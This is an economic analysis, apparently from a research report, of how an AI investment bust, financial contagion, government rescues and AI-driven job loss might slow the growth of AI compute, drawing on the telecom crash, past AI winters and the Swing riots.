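Promises by AI developers are weaker. According to *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Anthropic disclosed about $657 billion of infrastructure deals when it filed to go public, and it cannot cancel $498 billion of that even if it never uses the capacity. Its suppliers will collect that money only if Anthropic keeps finding customers or investors. Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings said that financing tied to data centers and smaller AI firms may also create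 obligations his agency does not capture, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026).

Losses could also spread through companies that invest in their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer. Telecom suppliers did much the same in the 1990s by lending customers the money to buy their equipment. Onwurah (2026), in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, describes working for a supplier that failed.

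The last channel is household wealth. Shares make up about 35 percent of American households' net wealth, compared with 26 percent at the height of the dot-com bubble, according to sofokleous10.gr's *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026). People who lose money on shares tend to spend less, so restaurants and carmakers lose sales even if they have never bought AI.

### The European Central Bank's review

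The European Central Bank (ECB) discussed most of these channels in its Financial Stability Review of November 18, 2026. It estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. That is well above Moody's $2.8 trillion for five companies, perhaps because the ECB counted more companies or more types of commitment. The ECB compared the rapid shift to debt with both the dot-com bubble and the American mortgage bubble, but did not call AI a bubble. It also warned that much of the debt runs longer than the useful life of the chips it pays for.

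Euro area banks do not seem very exposed to AI companies. As of June they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, of which €11 billion had not yet been drawn, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The full commitment is less than 0.1% of the banks' assets, although it may leave out bank loans to private credit funds that lend to AI companies. The ECB called the banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks and was more worried about other financial firms, whose safeguards it considers "less developed", according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

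Investment funds are the clearest worry because many let investors withdraw money quickly. If AI shares and bonds fell and many investors withdrew at once, the funds would have to sell assets, pushing prices down further. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned of this in a speech on November 16, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. He added that problems in the funds, AI and government debt could occur at the same time.

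In an earlier test from May 2026, ECB staff simulated a severe global shock to private credit. Direct losses at euro area financial institutions were "limited", according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds could lose more as the prices of shares, risky bonds and loans fall in response.

Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's financial policy committee judged in April that weaknesses in risky credit markets were getting worse, and asked for more work on AI. Realtid also cites warnings from the Federal Reserve and from the IMF, which warned about a debt-financed AI boom. The authorities clearly think that AI losses could spread. But the ECB's findings point more to a painful episode among funds and insurers than to a repeat of 2008, at least in Europe.

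### How much damage economists expect

Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, expects the least damage. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), he ran the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy with and without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center spending was about 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. But he assumes that American companies import 75 percent of what they buy for data centers, and imports add nothing to US output. In the model, the buildout alone had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent when combined with the rise in share prices.

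If the data-center boom ended and the AI gains in the stock market vanished, the model would show roughly the reverse, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. Furman cautions that this is only one model. It represents financial trouble mostly through interest rates and asset prices, so it would largely miss a chain of lender failures.

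Paul Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008, is much gloomier. He is unsure of his own judgment on whether AI is a bubble, but in *After the Bubble Bursts* he argues that if it is, its collapse "will almost surely cause a recession", probably worse than the one after the dot-com boom. He expects unemployment to stay high for years even if the recession is short. He later calculated that American shares would lose about $25 trillion if their total value returned to its 2019 level relative to GDP, according to fraza.ua's *Пол Кругман попередив про ризик рецесії у США через ІІ-бульбашку* (2026).

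Jared Bernstein, who held Furman's old job under Joe Biden, takes a view between theirs. He and Ryan Cummings think AI is probably a bubble. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), Bernstein told Krugman and Furman that the industry's revenue is just under $300 billion, and that he thinks it would take $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the planned spending. In econjared's *AI Bubble Update*, Bernstein and Cummings counted 45 falls of at least 10 percent in the American stock market since 1929. Of these, 29 came without a recession and 15 came with one, and it is not yet clear which group this autumn's fall will join. They think there is a good chance that losses at neoclouds and chipmakers will spread to other AI companies, but say it is too early to tell whether the wider economy will suffer.

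In October 2025, econjared's *The Intelligence is Artificial. The Bubble Looks Real* estimated that a one-third fall in seven large technology stocks would cut consumer spending by about $190 billion, a little over half a percent of GDP. That was a modest estimate of the damage, and Bernstein has since become more worried about borrowing.

Much of the disagreement is about how much people cut their spending when their shares fall. Furman has suggested that since the pandemic, Americans have changed their yearly spending by only about 1 cent for each dollar of share wealth gained or lost. The economist Dean Baker prefers the traditional figure of 3 cents. In Eurasia Review's *Mysteries Of The AI Bubble*, he calculates that a 30 percent fall in the market would destroy $24 trillion and cut consumption by $720 billion, or about 2 percent of GDP. At 1 cent, the cut would be $240 billion. Baker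 thinks Furman's figure is too low partly because official statistics count the rising cost of owning a home as investment, while families may see it as spending.

Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) assumes that spending falls by 2.7 cents for each dollar of share wealth lost, and still concludes that this autumn's loss would not by itself turn growth negative. At that rate, a $3 trillion loss cuts spending by about $80 billion.

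| Estimate | Assumed shock | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | Data-center boom ends and AI share gains vanish | About 0.5 points less growth, then 0.25; no recession |
| Bloomberg Economics | Shares fall 20% and builders freeze projects | Growth in 2027 of 0.4% instead of about 2% |
| Baker | Shares fall 30% and AI investment collapses | Recession almost certain |
| Krugman | The AI bubble bursts | Recession almost certain, then a slow recovery |

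sofokleous10.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes the June scenario from Bloomberg Economics, in which US output would shrink for two quarters in a row and world output would fall by more than $1 trillion. Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips, would be among the biggest losers. Bloomberg's economists thought such a shock would look more like 2000 than 2008.

Furman assumes that data-center spending falls back to its old trend and finds little effect on the US economy, even though such a fall would greatly slow compute growth. A sharp slowdown in compute may therefore not require a severe recession, and without one, Washington would have less reason to step in.

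### The prospects of a government rescue

A government could help lenders, households or the builders of data centers. Only help for the builders would be aimed at compute, but help for lenders might have almost the same effect. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy company bonds. Borrowing costs fell and large companies could sell bonds again, though the Fed ultimately bought only about $14 billion of them. If the Fed did something similar after an AI crash, the hyperscalers could sell bonds again, and the Fed might unintentionally restart the buildout.

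Direct government support could keep AI scaling going after a crash. With a full federal guarantee, CoreWeave could borrow $10 billion at close to the government's own rate of about 5 percent. It would pay around $0.5 billion a year in interest, instead of the $1.8 billion implied by its recent bond yields. A guarantee also costs the government little at first, because it pays only if the borrower defaults. The six companies that Moody's tracks may need more than $350 billion of outside money in 2027, about 1 percent of GDP, which Washington could afford to guarantee. Lenders would then have little reason to ask whether the chips would earn back their cost.

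Advocates of such support would probably argue that construction workers and electricians would lose jobs and that falling share prices would reduce spending. American officials would also fear that China would keep building while American companies stopped. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that the country must not go backwards.

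Yet earlier that month Sacks had ruled out a federal bailout for AI, saying that if one developer failed, others would take its place. He was responding to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who had suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She quickly withdrew the suggestion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. But in October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers.

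The federal government has already put money into related businesses without a crash. It took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025. That November, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. President Trump also watches the stock market closely. He apparently urged Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang in late November, according to econjared. No public money was involved, but the episode suggests that a long slump in AI shares would alarm him.

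Still, there are good reasons to doubt a large rescue would follow. If 75 percent of data-center spending goes abroad, a collapse would eliminate many jobs in Taiwan and South Korea and fewer in the United States. A data center also keeps working when its owner goes bankrupt, so the government could let shareholders and lenders take their losses without losing the compute. Voters who had just backed limits on data centers would probably resent paying for more of them.

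A rescue would also be harder to finance than in 2008. The federal deficit is above 6 percent of GDP, as Bernstein noted in Chapman's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown*. Federal debt held by the public is more than 100 percent of GDP, up from about 35 percent before the 2008 crisis. Bloomberg's economists assumed in June that the Fed would cut interest rates three or four times in response to a crash, but by November investors expected it to raise rates because of inflation.

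Krugman predicts no fiscal response if the bust comes within two years, because the White House and Congress would not agree on one, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Furman is less sure, because Trump spent aggressively during the COVID pandemic, and he thinks Trump might want to sign stimulus checks again. Checks would support household spending, and therefore advertising revenue, but would do little for a neocloud.

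Emergency help for the financial system therefore seems more likely than a guarantee for data centers. It would be most likely in a severe crisis, which is also when compute growth would otherwise slow the most. Rivalry with China is probably the best political argument for going further, because it does not depend on American jobs. Any direct aid might come with safety conditions, but a government that owned part of an AI developer would also profit from its growth.

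### What the telecom bust left behind

The closest precedent for an AI investment bust is the collapse of telecom companies between 2000 and 2002. They had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic, which grew much more slowly than they expected. American carriers cut their annual capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003, from well over $100 billion. Furman puts current spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, a larger share of GDP than telecom spending reached at its peak.

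Much of the new fiber was unused at first. A widely quoted estimate from 2001 put the share in use in the United States at less than 3 percent. This was partly deliberate. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber itself, so companies laid spare strands while the ground was open. Better equipment had also multiplied the data each strand could carry, so carriers needed fewer strands.

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. WorldCom filed in July, listing more than $100 billion of assets, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Onwurah recalls that the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99 percent of their market value. The federal government did not bail out either carrier, and their networks kept running.

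Internet traffic kept growing at close to 100 percent a year through the worst of the bust. The price of sending data fell steeply, and companies could cheaply use cables that others had paid to lay. Investors lost their money, but the cables they had funded gave the internet the capacity for online video. Google was looking for unused fiber by 2005, the year YouTube started.

An AI bust could follow the same path for a while, and OpenAI or a hyperscaler could rent a failed neocloud's chips for less. Less responsible users could also get cheap chips.

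### The AI winters

AI research has had its own busts, known as AI winters. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His 1973 report found that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and afterwards the council supported substantial AI work at only a few universities. In the United States, Congress had pressed the Pentagon to pay only for research with a clear military use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $15 million over five years on computers that could understand speech. It let the program end in 1976 and declined to fund a successor.

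Some of that work moved elsewhere. IBM kept developing speech recognition based on statistics, an approach that later dominated the field. Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules taken from doctors. MYCIN helped inspire the next boom, in expert systems.

That boom ended in the late 1980s. Companies had been spending roughly half a billion dollars a year on specialized computers to run AI programs, but cheaper general-purpose machines matched their performance and the market collapsed in 1987. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply around the same time. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort costing about $400 million, ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. By one count, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been sold by the end of 1993.

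Neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI models, improved anyway. In 1989 a group at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s banks were using its successors to read more than a tenth of American checks. This research needed only a few people and an ordinary computer, so it could continue on a telephone company's research budget.

The two AI winters barely slowed the growth of compute. Researchers associated with Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months from the 1950s to 2010. AI researchers used chips that the industry was improving for banks, offices and video games, so progress in chips depended little on demand from AI. Today AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money for research, and chips might improve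 more slowly. A modern AI winter would therefore probably slow compute far more than the earlier ones did, though small teams could still find better training methods.

### Why old chips lose value faster than old fiber

Buried fiber lasts for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. Bernstein puts their working life at five to six years, but they become outdated sooner. If a dollar buys 49 percent more computing each year, computing that cost $100 three years ago costs about $30 today. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work, so an owner may switch them off while they still function.

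The next table shows two consequences. The middle column gives the cost of buying the same computing power new. The right-hand column assumes that chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year until all buying stopped, and that every chip lasts exactly five years.

| Years later | Cost of the same compute, bought new | Compute still running after buying stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 98% |
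| 2 | 45% | 95% |
| 3 | 30% | 85% |
| 4 | 20% | 61% |
| 5 | 14% | 0% |

Compute hardly shrinks in the first two years after buying stops, because about 60 percent of the chips are less than a year old at that point. The chips then wear out at nearly the same time, and the glut is gone by the fifth year. After the telecom bust, by contrast, companies could wait several years for demand because the fiber stayed in good condition.

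In practice the decline would be less abrupt, because some chips run for longer than five years and buying would not stop completely. Resale values also depend on how scarce chips are. Rents for CoreWeave's older chips rose this autumn, which one would not expect from the middle column. In a bust, bankrupt companies would sell chips while customers were cutting back, so prices could fall faster than the table shows.

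The rapid fall in chips' value is bad for lenders, as the ECB warned. If a lender finances chips with a ten-year loan and the borrower fails in year five, the chips may be worth a seventh of what they cost. A lender who insists on repayment within three or four years is much safer, but the borrower then needs to earn high rents on the chips from the start.

Some of the investment lasts. Just under a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus goes into the building and its power connections, which can serve several generations of chips. If companies started buying chips again three years after a crash, most of the old compute would still be running, and companies could put the new chips into buildings that already had electricity.

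## How much work AI has displaced so far

Job loss could slow the growth of compute if displaced workers spend less, which would reduce the income of the companies that buy chips, or if they vote for restrictions on AI. Both effects depend on how many people lose work and how quickly. In early December 2026 the American labor market showed little sign of mass displacement, although young people were having trouble getting hired.

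### What the unemployment rate misses

AI can hurt workers through layoffs, reduced hiring and lower wages. Fear of job loss can also change how people spend and vote, even if they keep their jobs.

Only layoffs show up quickly in the unemployment rate. The rate counts people who have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it, as a share of everyone working or looking. Someone who loses a job usually starts looking at once. A graduate who cannot find an office job may wait tables, return to university or give up looking, and none of these counts as unemployment. If 10 percent of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it shrinks by 27 percent in three years without laying anyone off. Workers who earn less or worry about their jobs still count as employed.

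US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month. But retirements and immigration restrictions have shrunk the workforce so much that keeping unemployment steady now takes at most about 40,000 new jobs a month, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. Weekly new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000, the fewest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *What to make of recent unemployment data* (2026), though the Thanksgiving holiday lowered the figure a little.

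Hindustan Times (2026) reported that economists expected hourly pay in November to be 3 percent higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years. Prices were rising 3.8 percent a year in October, so the average worker was probably losing purchasing power. But the war in Iran has raised fuel prices, so that loss is weak evidence of AI's effect on wages.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

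Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28 percent of that month's total, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. They cited it for 54,694 cuts in the same months of 2025, less than 5 percent of the total, according to BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025). AI's share of the eleven-month total rose to 21 percent in 2026, partly because cuts for all reasons fell 41 percent.

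The monthly figures vary widely. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that there were only 1,265 AI-related cuts in October. One large company can account for much of a month's total, and its cuts may be years away. Blumenfeld (2026) notes in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Technology companies had made up most of the earlier cases, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the Challenger firm, saw a possible warning sign in consumer-goods makers and insurers now citing AI.

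Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 American job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters (2026), citing a Yahoo Finance report. Challenger's count over roughly the same period is about 193,000. Goldman's October figure of 1,200 is also very close to Challenger's. The two counts may rely on much the same announcements, so they can't be counted as independent evidence.

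Employers' explanations are also unreliable. An executive who overhired during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Neither count includes jobs that a company quietly leaves unfilled.

Even if every attribution is correct, AI-related announcements in 2026 amount to less than 1 percent of all layoffs. American employers have laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month in recent years. Announcements are also a poor guide to unemployment. Employers announced 1,206,374 cuts in 2025, nearly as many as the 1,223,993 announced in 2008, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). But the unemployment rate rose by more than two percentage points during 2008 and by about half a point in 2025.

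In a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, employers that use AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff, People Matters reports. Eleven percent had cut staff in the past year, and only a fraction of those called AI a major reason. This does not show that AI creates jobs overall, because growing companies may be quicker to adopt AI and may take customers from rivals that then lay people off. Among employers that reported AI-related cuts, nearly half said young workers had suffered more than experienced ones, while 9 percent said the reverse.

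The survey also found that far more workers feared losing their jobs to AI than had lost them. Sixteen percent were extremely or very worried that it would happen within a year, and another 40 percent were at least somewhat concerned.

### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of lost hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

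Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4 percent.

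The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others. Base pay hardly changed. The authors stress that they have not proved that AI caused this pattern.

Critics have offered several other causes. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation looks weak, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked and hardly changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to 9 points and leaves it only weakly significant. Something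 other than AI may have hurt graduates' prospects. But AI might also hurt graduates in particular, because it is good at the textbook knowledge colleges teach. If so, the adjustment would remove part of AI's real effect.

Remote work is the most developed rival explanation. Beginners are harder to train and supervise over video, so companies that let people work from home may prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do at home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When the analysis included both, the remote-work effect remained,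 but the AI effect shrank sharply and often disappeared. Firms and regions that actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors later.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, and the 18-point difference shrank only to 15. The two studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at how companies divide new hires between junior and senior workers, whereas the payroll study counts young workers in each occupation. The payroll study also finds that the losses occur mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to improve their own work, a pattern that remote work would not obviously produce.

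The Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that only 3.7 percent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, says in *Class of 2026* (2026) that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This evidence weakens the claim that AI caused the early decline more than the claim that it has widened the gap since.

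National surveys are inconclusive. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that unemployment among graduates in exposed occupations rose by about half a percentage point while their hourly earnings rose 2.6 percent. The decline in employment fell mainly on young workers without degrees, which fits poorly with the usual focus on graduates. Another study, cited by Lambert and Schindler, found that starting pay for junior jobs at exposed firms fell by 6.3 percent. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, especially where it can do the whole task, but the 19 percent gap is closer to an upper limit on its effect than to an estimate of it.

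### Why speed matters

Unemployment depends more on how fast AI eliminates jobs than on how many it eliminates. A displacement shock can be defined as AI-driven job loss that raises the unemployment rate by at least two percentage points within eighteen months. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but in the United States it would mean about 3.4 million more people out of work, enough for almost everyone to notice.

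Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in December 2007 to 10.0 percent in October 2009. In spring 2020 it jumped from 3.5 to 14.8 percent in two months, but most of the people who lost jobs expected to be called back, and the rate was below 7 percent by the end of the year. Jobs that AI eliminates would be less likely to return.

Suppose AI eliminates eight million American jobs, about 5 percent of the total. The table shows the results if the losses are spread evenly over eighteen months or ten years, and if displaced workers take six or twelve months on average to find new work.

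| | Lost over 18 months | Lost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost per month | 444,000 | 67,000 |
| Extra unemployed at the peak, six-month search | 2.5 million | 0.4 million |
| Added to the unemployment rate | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Extra unemployed at the peak, twelve-month search | 4.1 million | 0.8 million |
| Added to the unemployment rate | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

The fast loss would probably come with the longer job search, because so many people would be competing for the same vacancies, and it would then qualify as a displacement shock. The slow loss would fall far short of that. Employers could achieve much of it by not replacing people who retire, and new companies would have time to hire. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that AI eliminates jobs before it creates them, so a fast loss would happen before many of the new jobs appeared.

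The payroll study allows a rough estimate of how many jobs AI has displaced so far. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace, the ADP sample would contain at most about 1.2 percent more workers. Nationally, that would be 1.9 million jobs over 43 months, or around 45,000 a month. This almost certainly overstates AI's effect, because AI may not have caused the entire gap, ADP's clients have unusually many exposed jobs, and some of the young people found other work. Even this figure is about a tenth of the pace in the fast case.

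Cameron reports that Goldman's economists expect little hiring or firing through 2027, with larger effects from AI in later years. They add that the damage may not show until a recession, because employment in routine jobs fell sharply in past recessions and did not recover.

### Whether lost wages would mean less compute

When workers lose their jobs, they spend less, and other businesses lose sales. If those businesses buy fewer advertisements, Google and Meta have less money for chips. But the wages that employers save become profits, lower prices or payments to AI companies.

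Suppose employers cut $100 billion of pay and buy $20 billion of AI services to do the work. The displaced workers spend $70 billion less, since they still have savings and some benefits. If employers pass the remaining $80 billion on to customers as lower prices, customers can spend enough on other things to make up most or all of the loss. If employers keep it as profit and shareholders spend only a tenth of it, consumer spending falls by $62 billion. Either way, AI companies receive $20 billion more, much of which they will spend on compute.

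The best-known argument that this process would end badly is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published in February 2026 with the investor Alap Shah. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction", according to OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of that week's fall in share prices to the essay.

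In the scenario, companies begin replacing office workers in early 2026, and their profits and share prices rise. The displaced workers spend less. Companies that lose sales protect their profits by buying more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes the trouble spreading to private credit and the $13 trillion mortgage market. A recession begins in the second quarter of 2027, according to Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, and by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

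The first step in Citrini's scenario, mass layoffs of office workers in 2026, has not happened. Share prices did peak in October, but they did so because investors worried about debt, interest rates and data centers, not layoffs. To reach 10.2 percent on Citrini's schedule, unemployment would have to rise six percentage points in about a year and a half, faster than it did in 2008 and 2009.

In its reply, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the large trading firm Citadel Securities doubts that companies could replace workers so quickly. It argues that automating most office work would take far more compute than exists, so the price of compute would rise until some workers were cheaper than AI. This autumn's rising chip rents fit that argument, though more efficient models could weaken it by doing the same work with fewer chips. If Citadel is right, a slowdown in compute growth would also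 slow displacement, which is one of the causes of a labor backlash.

Citrini is more convincing when it expects displaced workers to spend less. The dispute is about who benefits from the money companies save. Citrini writes of "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but does little for ordinary households. Citadel replies that cheaper production lowers prices and raises real incomes. It also objects that falling demand alongside rising output would violate economic accounting, according to IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*. Total spending must equal total output, but output can fall to match spending, as it does in any recession. Citadel's argument about prices is stronger, but it holds only if competition forces companies to pass on their savings, and even then prices may fall too slowly to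 help people who have just lost their jobs.

The claim that struggling companies would buy more AI is plausible, given Goldman's point about past recessions. But a company short of cash may instead postpone new software, and it cannot easily reorganize its work in a few months. Citrini's last step, widespread mortgage trouble, requires well-paid borrowers to stay out of good work long enough to exhaust their savings, and there is no sign of that yet.

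If Citrini's loop took hold, it might not slow compute growth much at first. Companies would be buying more AI while consumers bought less of everything else, so revenue from AI services could rise as advertising revenue fell. Compute growth would slow later if falling share prices and defaults cut off the borrowed money that pays for new data centers. Displacement is therefore a weaker economic brake than an investment bust, and whether it slows AI probably depends more on politics.

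### Jobs that depend on the buildout

Spending on data center construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, almost double that of a year earlier, Hindustan Times reports. Construction companies added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026, after losing 4,000 in 2025. Factories added 101,000, after losing 113,000. These gains total 196,000 jobs, more than the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI through November, but the AI boom accounts for only part of the gains.

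A bust would put many of these jobs at risk at once, along with jobs in shops and restaurants whose customers had lost money on shares. Under Okun's law, a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about half a percentage point when output falls 1 percent below its normal path. By that rule, about 400,000 more people would be unemployed in Furman's mild case, where growth is half a point lower in the first year. Nearly 1.4 million more would be unemployed in the Bloomberg Economics scenario, where growth in 2027 is 0.4 percent instead of about 2 percent.

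Both figures are well above the 214,218 job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The larger figure is below the 1.9 million missing jobs in the most generous reading of the payroll data, but that shortfall built up over three and a half years. Electricians and factory workers who lost their jobs in a bust would appear in the unemployment figures within weeks.

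## From job loss to political restriction

Job loss leads to demands to slow AI only when people believe that AI took the jobs. An electrician who loses work because a data center project collapses, for example, will probably want construction to start again. Even when people blame AI, several more things have to happen before a law or contract reduces how much compute companies buy.

### The steps from a lost job to a rule

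Suppose an insurance company uses AI to do the work of half its claims staff. Six things have to happen for this to lead to a rule that slows AI.

1. Grievance: the workers lose income or status and think it unfair. Generous severance pay or a quick move to another job can prevent this.
2. Blame: they hold AI responsible. They may instead blame their managers, immigrants, foreign competitors or the government.
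3. Organization: they join others who can strike, vote or campaign together. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and few of those work in offices.
4. Demand: they ask for limits on AI, when they could ask for money, retraining or tariffs.
5. Law or contract: a legislature or an employer agrees. AI companies lobby against limits, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage state AI laws.
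6. Enforcement: someone checks that companies comply. An inspector can see a driverless crane, but may never learn that software wrote a report.

So far AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs, which makes even the early steps toward political restriction difficult. A graduate whose job applications go unanswered has no colleagues to organize with. She also cannot tell which employers would have hired her if AI did not exist.

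### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830 to 1832

In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. The Swing riots, named after their mythical leader, Captain Swing, spread across England in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Hand threshing had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of about five.

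In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and records in farm surveys, then compared those locations with where riots occurred across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a known machine and in 13.6 percent of the others.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines regardless of how likely their workers were to riot. With this method, the estimate rises from about 0.4 extra riots per machine to about 6.5. The larger figure is hard to take literally, because each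 recorded machine probably stands for several unrecorded ones. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those appear in the advertisements.

The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, probably because displaced workers could find jobs in those towns. If AI creates enough jobs elsewhere, it may likewise provoke less anger. Farmers had been buying more of the machines since about 1810, but the riots began only after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. AI could similarly displace workers for years without much protest until a recession made their situation worse.

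The rioters did not win a law against threshing machines. The army suppressed them, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. The riots may still have slowed mechanization. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that areas with riots adopted technology and filed patents more slowly for decades. The published article omits this claim, so the claim is only weak evidence that unrest can hold a technology back.

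### Robots and elections

Unlike most of the rioters of 1830, workers who lose out to machines today can vote, and several studies have examined whom they vote for.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 election. They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and from how many robots per thousand workers each industry had added nationally since 2011, so an area with many car factories scored higher than one with many hospitals. They then measured the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

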